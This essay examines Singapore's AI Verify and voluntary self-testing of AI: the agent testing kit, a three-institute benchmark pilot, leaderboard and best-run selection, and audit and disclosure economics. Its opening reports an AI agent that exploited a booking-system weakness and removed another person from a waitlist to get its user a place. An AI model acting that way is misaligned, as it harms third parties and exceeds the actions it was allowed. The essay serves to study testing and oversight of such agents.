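An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks, such as searching files or making bookings, with little human supervision. Testers need to check its actions as well as its final answer. One agent in Australia, asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place might have recorded a success.

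IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited this case on 14 October 2026 when he launched the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the kit has four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

In the first step, the tester might identify the risk that the gym agent changes other people's bookings. In the second, the tester could build a mock booking system with a full class and a deliberate security hole, and ask the agent to book a place in the class. In the third, the tester would read the log to see whether the agent joined the waitlist, told the user that the class was full or used the hole. In the fourth, the tester would repeat the test after a change to the model or the booking system, and watch for similar behaviour in real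 use.

*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that testers using the kit examine which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and what it decided as it worked. They also check for erroneous or unauthorised actions, whether the agent kept within its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked. IMDA had already launched a governance framework for agents in January. According to *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, that framework called for tests of overall execution accuracy, policy adherence and tool use.

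Examining each action also helps because small errors accumulate. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, it will complete a 20-step task without an error only about 82% of the time. Testers can use the log to see where the agent went wrong and whether it recovered.

Log analysis requires a log that records every action, preferably somewhere the agent can't edit it. A person can read a few dozen long logs but probably not several thousand, so a company testing at scale may use another language model to read them, with all the faults of an automated judge. A mock booking system will also lack some of the real one's weaknesses, which is a good reason for the monitoring in step four.

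More than 20 deployers and testers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, helped develop the agent kit. As with AI Verify, companies that sell the technology had a say in how to test it.

### Three institutes test one model

Even testers with nothing to gain can get different results from the same model. In October and November 2024, government AI safety institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran a joint exercise for their international network. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and met weekly to compare their work. They used public benchmarks that were already too easy for leading models, because the aim was to study the process of testing. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these results for the two benchmarks that all three ran:

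| Institute | School maths problems (GSM8K), accuracy | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after debugging | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3% ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7% ± 0.3 |

On the maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, yet their first results differed by 6.5 percentage points. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning. A model that reaches the limit before stating its answer gets no mark, even if its reasoning was sound.

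The reading test includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model will make something up. Here the institutes varied their instructions on purpose. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, while the Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving the prompt. The American score came out 9.4 points above the British one. (The F1 score combines precision and completeness in a single number.)

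The margins of error in the table are all below one point, but they evidently don't cover the differences between methods, so either institute's result would look more precise on its own than it is. Both reading scores were correct, but the American institute measured what the model can do with careful prompting, while the British institute measured what it does with plain instructions. A company testing a finished chatbot has less freedom in prompting, because its system prompt is part of the product, but it still chooses the marking software and the test questions.

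Singapore's team could see that 89.9% was suspicious because two other teams had scored higher. A company testing alone has no such comparison. It will probably look for a bug if a low score puts its product below the passing mark, but it has much less reason to look if a bug has raised the score. Honest engineers can therefore produce inflated results just by stopping when the score looks right. To address this, the institutes discussed registering the experiment's design before running it and agreeing on how to report negative results.

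### Picking the best of several attempts

The lender in the sample report would need new test records each time it tried its luck again. A chatbot's maker can just rerun the same test, because the application can give different answers to the same prompts. Suppose a chatbot's true rate of safe answers is right at the passing mark, so that it passes half of its test runs. If the company runs the test five times, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

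$$1 - 0.5^5 = \frac{31}{32} \approx 97\%$$

If the company shows customers only the passing run, the score is genuine and the impression is false.

Something similar can happen on public leaderboards. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, found that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best score. In the most extreme case, the researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. More data can help a company tune its models to what the site's voters like.

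Chatbot Arena's operators disputed the findings. They said that the paper contained errors, that their policy on pre-release testing was public, and that a company that chose to submit more models was not treating its rivals unfairly. They have a point about product development, since a company ought to try several versions and release the best. New votes after release should also gradually correct a lucky score. But a rival that submitted one version had fewer chances at a high score, and readers of the leaderboard couldn't see how many versions had been tried for each entry. Private self-testing has no later votes to correct the result.

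The safeguards available to the lender, a written plan and a log of every run, would work here too. The plan would also have to name the judge and set the number of runs, and the company would have to report every run, including abandoned ones. It should keep some test prompts from its developers. Otherwise they can fix only the specific failures the test found, and the application may pass a retest without being much safer on other questions.

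IMDA asks for part of this in the January kit. Companies should set thresholds before testing, to avoid "moving goalposts", and may change them afterwards only with evidence and a written record. IMDA also recommends repeated runs, with the average, minimum and maximum scores. If a company published all three, a lucky run would be much easier to spot. These are improvements on AI Verify.

But the advice gives companies some discretion. For a novel application, a company may set its threshold after a quick trial on part of the test data, so it can base the threshold on the application's own performance. Companies short of money may run the full test once and repeat only a smaller part. Fixing a threshold in advance also doesn't prevent a company from changing the judge after seeing the first results.

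The agent kit's third step calls for analyzing logs, but these record what the agent did during a test, not how many tests the company ran. A customer who read a complete and accurate log of one successful run could not learn from it that four earlier runs had failed. Testing software could number every run automatically and print the total on the report, which would place almost no burden on an honest company.

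## What do defenders and critics of voluntary self-testing claim?

A company that tests its own system can choose the data, the measure and the run it shows to customers. Defenders of self-testing argue that the company also knows more about the system than anyone else and can fix a fault before the product reaches the public. Some add that a government that begins with voluntary tests will write better rules later. Critics doubt that companies make much use of these advantages when nobody checks, and they worry that a tidy report makes customers and politicians too comfortable.

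### The case for letting companies test themselves

Raji, Smart and colleagues explained in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that outside auditors can usually only send inputs to a finished model and look at the outputs, because companies protect training data and earlier versions as trade secrets. Outside audits also tend to happen after launch, when the system may already have harmed people. A company's own auditors can follow a project from the first design document and recommend dropping it.

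Suppose a lender's model rejects too many applicants from one district. An outsider could detect the pattern by submitting thousands of invented applications, while the lender's staff could look in the training data and find the cause. Perhaps most of the records from that district came from one branch with a fraud problem.

Raji and colleagues proposed an internal audit with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. In one of their invented examples, a photo booth takes a picture when it detects a smile. During scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for and whom it could affect. During mapping, they interview the engineers, list ways the product could fail, and realise it may not work for autistic people or people from cultures with different smiling habits. They then collect documents on the model and its data, which show that about 78% of the people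 in the training images are 45 or younger. All this happens before anyone runs a test, when the design is still easy to change.

This is a good argument for internal auditing, but the process is more demanding than AI Verify. A dedicated audit team leads it, whereas AI Verify lets developers test their own model. Raji and colleagues also advise against yes-or-no questions, which can turn a checklist into box-ticking, and suggest asking engineers to describe how they assess ethical risks. AI Verify's process checks are close to the yes-or-no questions they warn about.

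Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google, which now has a vote on the AI Verify Foundation's governing committee. The ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was then a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google. But the paper presents internal audits as a complement to outside ones. In November 2021, Raji went on to propose a national board to certify outside auditors, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*.

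The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) came to a similar view after collecting public comments. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), it judged that companies' own evaluations benefit from better access and were, at the time, "more mature and robust" than independent ones. For the point about maturity, it cited five commenters: the software company Workday, the US Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations. They were in a good position to know, but they also had an interest in the answer. NTIA added that internal evaluations improve a system only if the results reach the right people in the company and management cares about them.

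Keeping results private can also make testing more thorough. BSA, a software trade association, told the NTIA that forcing companies to publish internal assessments would "result in less thorough examinations that do not surface as many issues". Engineers who expect a hostile lawyer to read their findings may avoid looking for problems they can't quickly fix. AI Verify fits this argument because it keeps the model and customer records inside the company. A bank or hospital might not run the test otherwise.

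The toolkit is also open source, so a firm with ten employees pays no licence fee and needs only staff time to use it. If the firm didn't test its own system, it realistically might not have it tested at all.

IMDA started with voluntary tools partly to learn. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, report that in mid-2023 Singapore's officials wanted to learn from industry how it was using AI before working out what regulation might be needed. Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University (SMU), has since developed this into the fullest defence of the Singaporean approach in *Assurance as Infrastructure*, an August 2026 essay for the Tech for Good Institute. He describes three layers: existing laws that already cover many harms from AI, narrow new laws for urgent problems, and testing that lets companies show how they have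 assessed their systems. Lim says that testing lets regulators "discover what works practically before deciding what to mandate", and lets companies design for requirements they can test instead of guessing what a law means.

AI Verify's history supports this. If Singapore had made the toolkit's technical tests compulsory at the launch in May 2022, the law would have required companies to run tests that didn't work on chatbots. ChatGPT appeared six months later. Amending a law takes longer than updating software, though Lim points out that Singapore's parliament can pass a narrow law in about five weeks.

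Lim also expects some voluntary guidance to become compulsory in practice. A government agency might demand test results from bidders, or an insurer might ask for them before covering a hospital's diagnostic software. The government could speed this up by using its own tools in the public sector.

Lim argues that domestic law alone in a small, open economy like Singapore can't change how foreign companies build the most advanced models, and that the country attracts international firms partly by being predictable. Allen and colleagues add that a country that imports most of its technology may want to avoid rules that conflict with those of the United States, the European Union or China, which each regulate AI differently.

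In *From Soft Law to Soft Power*, Ryan Hagemann, a policy lead at IBM, defends this kind of "soft law", meaning guidance that creates expectations without being legally enforceable. Hagemann argues that it builds consensus, leaves governments free to experiment, and may forestall "overly-prescriptive, knee jerk reactions from political forces". The Center for Industry Self-Regulation, part of a US business organisation, paid for the work. Hagemann writes in a personal capacity, but IBM is a premier member of the AI Verify Foundation. Hagemann admits that soft law may leave companies unsure of their legal position in the long run, and that critics can accuse agencies of bypassing the normal process for making rules.

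### The case that self-testing is mostly for show

Much of the critics' case predates modern AI. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999), Michael Power of the London School of Economics described an "explosion" of auditing in the United Kingdom and North America from the early 1980s, as governments and companies extended it from accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He traced this to political demands for accountability. Politicians and the public wanted audits to deliver more than auditors could, and the checking sometimes harmed the organisations under audit.

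Value-for-money audits, for example, were supposed to show whether public policies worked, but in practice they tended to concentrate on costs and measurable outputs, according to a summary of Power's research for the REF, the UK's assessment of university research. Counting a hospital's operations, for instance, is much easier than finding out whether the patients are better off. The score for "tests successfully run" in the AI Verify sample report has a similar weakness.

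The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had already described how an organisation can satisfy such checks without changing its work. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them. These structures bring legitimacy and resources, and organisations then keep them separate from their daily activities, which sociologists call decoupling.

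For example, a software firm might set up an AI ethics committee because its customers expect one. The committee meets every three months and keeps good minutes, while the engineers release a new version every week. If a checklist asks whether the firm has a body to oversee AI risks, the firm can honestly answer Yes and produce the minutes as evidence. The committee's members may take the work seriously, but readers learn very little about the product from the answer.

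Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School and Julia Trehu of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, raised similar concerns about AI in the Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). "Audit-washing" means taking credit for an audit without doing the work that would justify it. Goodman and Trehu consider self-audits without clear standards a common form of it. They write that an internal audit alone cannot create public accountability, and that a company could use one to make claims nobody else can verify.

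But the main cases they discuss involve outside auditors. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned how independent the auditors were and how much they had examined, and people had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the result.

Facebook's civil rights audit was candid, but nothing obliged the company to adopt the auditors' proposals. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018, under pressure from Congress and campaigners, and it was led by a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union and a civil rights lawyer. Their harsh 89-page report of July 2020 called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all of them.

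Goodman and Trehu accept that self-audits might be enough under some conditions. They discuss a 2021 bill in Washington, DC, that would have required companies to audit their own algorithms for discrimination every year, keep records for five years and report to the attorney general. Civil rights law already defines the discrimination the companies would have looked for, and an official would have seen their methods. AI Verify has no fixed standard and doesn't guarantee that an official will read a company's report.

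*Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, makes a harsher critique. It calls fairness audits "legitimation theater" because they turn the political question of what counts as fair into a choice between measurements, which the company's own auditor usually makes. The company can then answer complaints by pointing to the audit, and regulators may decide they needn't look further. If so, a weak audit is worse than none, because without one the regulator might have investigated.

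This argument is mostly about audits that companies buy from other firms, but it applies at least as well to self-testing. The post also suggests that if one group's false positive rate is more than 20% higher than the others', the company should not deploy the system without an explicit written justification. Under this rule, the lender in the earlier two-group example would have had to justify its fourfold gap in writing, even if it preferred to advertise a measure that showed no gap.

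### Criticism of Singapore's approach

Few critics have specifically accused AI Verify of assurance theater. Power and the sociologists wrote decades before it existed, Goodman and Trehu surveyed laws in Europe, North America and Australia, and the ICLR post concerns fairness audits in general. Their arguments may well apply to AI Verify, but someone has to show that they do.

Writers on Singapore have mostly asked whether voluntary measures are enough. In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (2025), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Manoj Harjani credits the government with moving from "studies and papers" to a working tool. But Harjani finds it unclear whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines can deal with the more serious risks, and thinks deliberate attacks on AI systems have received too little attention. Allen and colleagues likewise say the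 lack of strict rules "raises questions about long-term accountability", and suggest that Singapore might benefit from stronger accountability measures.

Allen and colleagues also note that IMDA is both a regulator and a development agency charged with promoting the digital economy. Such an agency might hesitate to publish a test that embarrasses the companies it wants to attract. They see this dual role more favorably, noting that separate divisions do the two jobs and that the combination has probably suited Singapore's habit of making rules by consensus. The concern is reasonable, but they give no example of IMDA softening a test to please a company.

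The most political criticism is *A Difficult Act to Maintain* (2025), a reply by the director of SMU's Centre for Digital Law to Harjani's essay in the same magazine. It doesn't mention AI Verify. It describes light regulation as "a political and economic settlement" that strengthens Singapore's place in the global digital economy by helping capital and technology flow through the country, whereas governments usually present it as a way to stay flexible and protect innovation. On this view, choosing soft rules also means letting private companies build most of the infrastructure.

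The reply also disputes the idea that innovation needs protection from government. Public money, including from American defence spending and East Asian industrial policy, built much of the AI industry, and Singapore's own success owes a lot to state investment. The director suggests that Singapore may need to reconsider how much freedom it gives technology firms, and that particular sectors might need stricter rules.

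Lim, at the same university, would probably accept much of this description. Lim says openly that predictability attracts international firms and that AI matters to the country's productivity. The two sides disagree about whether the trade-off is good for the public, and a test report can't settle that.

### Where the arguments meet

The argument from access shows that companies should test their own systems. It doesn't rule out testing by others, and few of its defenders claim it does. The NTIA praised internal evaluations but called them "unlikely to be sufficient", because companies may be more lenient with themselves and independent checks have proved necessary in other fields. Outsiders lack access largely because companies refuse it, and a law or contract could change that. The companies' advantage in timing is harder to remove, because their engineers can find a fault and fix it the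 same day.

Critics have the stronger argument about secrecy. Engineers may be more candid in a document that no outsider will read, which supports the defenders' case, but such a document can't give outsiders any reason to trust the product. If the company plans to show the report to customers, there is much less reason to expect candour. A company could keep a frank internal record and give customers a polished AI Verify report, but customers would then get the less candid of the two.

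The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, suggested a partial solution in its comment to the NTIA. It said AI developers that can't easily or securely give outsiders enough access should publish which dangerous capabilities they test for, how they test for them, and what they would do if they found one. A lender could publish the same kind of information about its fairness tests without revealing its model or its customers' records.

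The argument that regulators learn from voluntary testing depends on what they see. AI Verify doesn't require companies to send their reports to IMDA, so the agency learns mainly from companies that join its pilots, and careless companies are presumably less likely to volunteer. This bias matters a lot if IMDA wants to know how often lenders in Singapore use unfair models, but much less if it wants to know whether a language model can reliably mark a chatbot's answers, because a few willing companies are enough to find that out.

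Progress towards firm standards has been uneven. IMDA hoped in 2022 to build industry norms, but companies still choose their own fairness metrics. The Starter Kit sets a firmer standard for some illegal material, with a threshold of zero failures. Lim's account would be more convincing with more examples like this.

Singapore's small size is a better argument for testing applications than for making the tests voluntary. Although the country can't tell an American developer how to train a model, it can tell a bank in Singapore what to check before using that model on customers. Lim relies on this, writing that for essential services the regulated Singaporean deployer stays accountable wherever its software runs. Defenders of voluntary testing therefore need another argument, such as the worry that companies would take their business elsewhere if the tests were mandatory.

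Lim also acknowledges that the model does not cover cases where someone abroad could use AI to attack Singaporean computers with no local deployer involved. Self-tests by Singaporean companies would not catch such an attack, even if they were compulsory, so security agencies or future laws would have to address it.

Defenders can fairly reply that outside audits have many of the same faults. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations, warns that claims about an AI audit are hard to verify, no matter whether the company, a contractor or an independent body carried it out. Goodman and Trehu quote an estimate from Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, that there were only 10 to 20 reputable auditing firms in 2022. Requiring outside audits by law that year might have led to many bad ones. Goodman and Trehu also accept that audits can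 take money from innovation and make it harder for small firms to compete. But these points are stronger as arguments against compulsory audits than as arguments for self-tests, and the supply of auditors can grow.

Power's later work is less pessimistic about auditing than the phrase "rituals of verification" suggests. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that auditing doesn't inherently undermine an organisation's values and may even enhance them. Decoupling isn't inevitable either, since the ethics committee in the earlier example would matter a great deal if it could stop a release.

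### Four claims inside the theater charge

People who call self-testing theater often make several claims at once. These claims need different evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The reports carry little information | Bad systems get reports about as favourable as those of good systems | Experts who see only the reports can tell which systems are likely to fail |
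| Self-testing does not change conduct | Companies release the same products they would have released anyway | Companies repair, delay or drop products because of the results |
| It creates unwarranted trust | Customers trust a system more than the report's contents justify | Customers ignore the reports, or read them with suitable doubt |
| It postpones binding rules | A government would have legislated sooner without the voluntary tool | The tool leads to binding rules as soon as, or sooner than, they would otherwise have come |

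To prove the full charge of assurance theater, a critic has to show that customers' trust rises, that the reports don't justify the rise, and that companies build their products as before. A defender only has to disprove one of these claims. For example, the charge fails if a lender finds an unfair gap and retrains its model, though customers might still trust the new model too much.

How informative a report is depends on the reader. A bank's risk officer would notice the poor accuracy in the sample report. A rejected applicant might not, and would be unlikely to receive the report anyway. Claims about how much reports inform people should therefore specify which people, and whether they see the full report or only a statement that the company used AI Verify.

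The effect of self-testing on companies' conduct is hard to measure because careful companies may be more willing to test. If companies that use AI Verify have fairer models than companies that don't, the testing may have helped, or their models may already have been fairer. A good study would follow companies before and after they started testing and compare them with similar companies that didn't test.

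Evidence of unwarranted trust has to show both that people trust a product and that the product doesn't merit that trust. A survey could find that people feel safer with a product "tested with AI Verify", but they would be mistaken only if the product were less safe than they believed.

The claim that self-testing delays binding rules is separate from the others. Useful self-testing might delay laws more effectively than theater would, because a government that sees companies finding and fixing faults has less reason to legislate. A two-year delay might spare a country a law that requires obsolete tests, or it might leave people unprotected from companies' unfair systems. Hagemann counts preventing hasty rules as a benefit of soft law, so a defender and a critic could agree that voluntary tools delay legislation but disagree about whether that is a reason to use them.

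## What can an outsider learn from a voluntary report, or from its absence?

A company that gets a bad result from AI Verify can keep the report to itself, so the reports customers see are probably better than the average report. Customers might also learn something when a company doesn't show a report. Economists have studied this question since the early 1980s, and their answer depends mostly on whether customers know which companies have run a test.

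### Why silence can be bad news

Buyers should think badly of a seller who keeps quiet about quality, as Grossman argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In Milgrom's example, buyers expect that anything a salesman leaves out is unfavourable to the product.

Suppose the quality of lenders' models is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and every lender has tested its model and knows its score. If no lender published, customers would assume that each model was average, at 0.5, so every lender with a score above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once those lenders had published, the rest would average 0.25, and those above 0.25 would gain by publishing too. The average of the remaining lenders would then fall to 0.125, and so on, until only the worst lender had nothing to gain. Economists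 call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, a government wouldn't need to make anyone publish.

The argument assumes that published scores are true and that publishing costs nothing. It also assumes that customers know each lender has a score, and that they draw the right conclusion when they don't see it.

The argument mostly holds if publishing has only a small drawback. If publishing hurt a lender as much as losing 0.1 points of quality, perhaps because competitors would learn which factors its model uses, lenders with scores below 0.2 would stay silent. Customers would still know that a silent lender's model was poor. The argument is much weaker when customers don't know whether a lender has a score to publish.

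### When customers can't tell who has tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast, so they can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding a bad one or has none.

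The same thing can happen with lenders. Quality again varies evenly from 0 to 1, but now only a share *p* of lenders have tested, and testing has nothing to do with quality. Tested lenders publish if their score is above some cutoff *x*. The silent group therefore contains all the untested lenders (a share 1 − *p*, with average quality ½) and the tested lenders below the cutoff (a share *px*, with average quality *x*/2). A customer's best estimate of a silent lender's quality is the weighted average of the two:

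$$\frac{px \cdot \frac{x}{2} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2}}{px + (1-p)}$$

A lender exactly at the cutoff does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this estimate must equal *x*. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{px^2}{2} + (1-p)x - \frac{1-p}{2} = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

| Share of lenders that have tested | Tested lenders stay silent below | Share of silent lenders that are hiding a result |
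|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.499 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Customers have reason to suspect a lender that reports no test results when nearly all lenders test, and most bad results then become public. But when hardly any lenders test, as with a voluntary tool that has few users, almost half of those that do can hide their scores, and customers have no good reason to hold it against them. An outsider cannot tell a lender that ran AI Verify and disliked the result from one that has never heard of it.

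The table slightly understates how suspicious customers should be of a company's silence, because it assumes that testing is unrelated to quality. A lender that already doubts its model has a reason not to test it, so untested models may be worse than average. Many companies, though, surely haven't tested for more ordinary reasons, such as lack of staff.

A public register could help outsiders interpret a missing report. If companies had to enter their name when they started a test, before they knew the result, a listed company with no report could not claim that it had never started testing. But as long as testing stayed voluntary, a company that feared the result could avoid the register by not testing.

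### When customers can't check the report either

The argument so far assumes that published scores are true. If any company could instead produce any report it liked at no risk, companies with bad models would produce the same reports as companies with good ones, and customers could learn nothing from a report or its absence. AI Verify falls between these extremes. Its software calculates real numbers, but the company chooses the data, the measures and which run to report.

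A report should raise a customer's confidence only if good systems are more likely to have one than bad systems are. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives this condition from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose 80% of lenders' models are fair. A fair model gets a favourable report 90% of the time, and an unfair one gets it 30% of the time. A customer who sees a favourable report should then believe that the model is fair with probability

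$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 92\%$$

If every lender runs the test five times, on independent samples, and shows only the best report, almost every fair model gets a favourable report, but so do 83% of the unfair ones (1 − 0.7⁵). The customer's confidence should then be only about 83%, barely above the 80% it would be without a report. Although no lender has lied about any number, a customer who doesn't know about the other four runs will still be 92% confident.

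Companies can make such claims more believable by promising to pay if they prove false. Grossman's paper is partly about warranties, which cost a seller of bad products more than a seller of good ones. A software vendor could promise to compensate a bank if an outside tester later found a fairness gap above five percentage points. A vendor that had reported only the best of five test runs would be more reluctant to make that promise.

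### Are people suspicious enough of silence?

Unravelling also needs sceptical customers. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In each round, a sender privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high ones.

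Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, although in theory they should reveal every number except perhaps 1. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough when a number was withheld. If senders withheld only ones and twos, equally often, the right guess for a withheld number would be 1.5. A receiver who guessed 3, the average of all five numbers, would be treating silence as uninformative.

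Senders who expected receivers to guess generously withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' lack of suspicion was a problem mainly when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses.

The experiment made it easy for receivers to be sceptical of silence. They knew that every sender had seen the number, so they couldn't put silence down to a lack of testing. Every number that a sender revealed was also true. Customers for AI systems have neither advantage, and many get little feedback. A bank may buy credit software once in several years and never learn how the rejected vendors' models would have performed. But a bank has more at stake than a player in a laboratory game and can hire an expert.

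### What happened with website seals

Edelman studied the market for seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged up to $7,999 a year for a seal and relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments.

Edelman judged which sites deserved trust by using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared these ratings with the seals for about half a million popular sites.

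| Sites | Number rated | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the sellers with the most to hide are the most eager to take part. If a seal is easy to get, a dubious site gains more from it than a famous shop does.

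The result could also arise because sites with seals tend to be more complicated, and a complicated site can fail an automated check in more ways. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms. The association with the TRUSTe seal was weaker but still negative and statistically significant.

BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its sites did better, with three failures where about seven would be expected, but the difference could be due to chance, and Edelman's regressions showed no statistically significant benefit from the seal. The scheme also stayed small, with only 631 certificates issued by the time it stopped accepting new applicants.

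TRUSTe's membership seems to have worsened over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The 2006 figure is lower than 5.4% because it includes less popular sites. Edelman had no ratings from the 1990s and had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor visited them. Still, the pattern fits a scheme that gained its reputation from good early members and then let worse ones benefit from it.

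TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal, that every successful applicant had to change something first, and that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred toward rating sites untrustworthy. Edelman had disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so readers have some reason for caution. But a tool that was too strict would also give more sites without seals bad ratings, so strictness alone can't explain the gap.

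A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured things like junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules didn't restrict, so a site could follow all of those rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. This is plausible, but the study didn't survey visitors.

If TRUSTe was right that every certified site had to make changes, the scheme had some effect on conduct and was not purely assurance theater, even if the seal misled visitors. But TRUSTe doesn't seem to have checked sites much after they joined. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe answered that complaints had led it to expel the company Gratis Internet. Carolyn Hodge, defending the programme in a comment under TRUSTe's post, wrote that some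 companies were no longer members because Edelman had pointed them out.

Adverse selection should be weaker with AI Verify than with TRUSTe. AI Verify is free, so nobody earns a fee by approving a bad applicant, and the Foundation doesn't sell a seal for users to display. A dubious vendor therefore gains less by taking part, unless it can use the toolkit's name as a seal.

### What the public can see of AI Verify

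There is no reliable public count of the companies that have used AI Verify. The ten companies named at the launch may include some that only commented on the toolkit, and the 2023 figure of more than 50 counts companies that expressed interest in the pilot. Anyone can download the toolkit and run it privately, so the Foundation may not know the total. An adoption figure isn't worth relying on unless it comes with a source and a definition of "use", since a company can download the toolkit or join the Foundation without running a test.

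Real reports are even harder to find. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Toolkit* offers one report for download, and it is the fictitious lender's. A company may have posted a real one on its own website, but customers have no register to search.

The AI Verify Foundation publishes user stories instead. Its *AI Verify users* lists seven, about six organisations: Dell, IBM, Resaro, Singapore Airlines, STRIDES Digital and X0PA, which makes hiring software. These are hardly typical users, since Dell, IBM and Resaro have votes on the Foundation's governing committee, and Singapore Airlines and X0PA helped develop the toolkit. One story is about Resaro testing an application for Singapore Airlines, which isn't self-testing.

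On its form for new stories, the Foundation asks companies why they used AI Verify, what they learned, what they did afterwards and whether they would recommend it. It doesn't ask for a test result, and the effect is visible in the published stories.

X0PA used the toolkit to check a model that predicts which job candidates an employer will shortlist. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Minimising Biases in Hiring*, the company spent about two weeks learning the toolkit and still uses it for fairness checks. Fairness metrics helped the company find where bias might occur and choose the model's inputs, which suggests that testing was useful. But the story doesn't name the metrics, the groups X0PA compared or the size of any gap, so an employer can't tell whether the model treats men and women alike.

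The account of Singapore Airlines' test is more candid. The airline tried AI Verify on Joey, a chatbot that answers staff questions about human resources, and found that the toolkit didn't support Joey's type of model. As AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success* explains, the airline relied on the testing framework and process checks where it could. It then added tests at different stages of its development process and improved the document that describes its models. A reader learns that the airline changed its practices, but not how often Joey was wrong.

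IBM tried the framework on credit risk, the same kind of use as in the sample report. AI Verify Foundation's *IBM’s Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify* reports positive feedback and suggests improvements to the technical tests, but gives no accuracy or fairness figures for the model.

Companies may show reports to customers privately. OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* reviewed the first 19 organisations to submit reports under a voluntary G7 framework, between February and April 2025. It found that companies selling to consumers often published detailed information about their systems, while those selling to other businesses often shared it only with clients. A bank might therefore benefit from a full AI Verify report that the public, including the people it refuses loans, never sees.

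AI Verify makes disclosure easier but doesn't require it, yet it has a reputation for openness. In a comment to the US government, a group of AI policy specialists wanted "responsible disclosure" to be a condition of certifying AI systems, "aligning with practices exemplified by Singapore's AI Verify". NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) quotes the comment in a footnote.

### Can the law punish false claims about testing?

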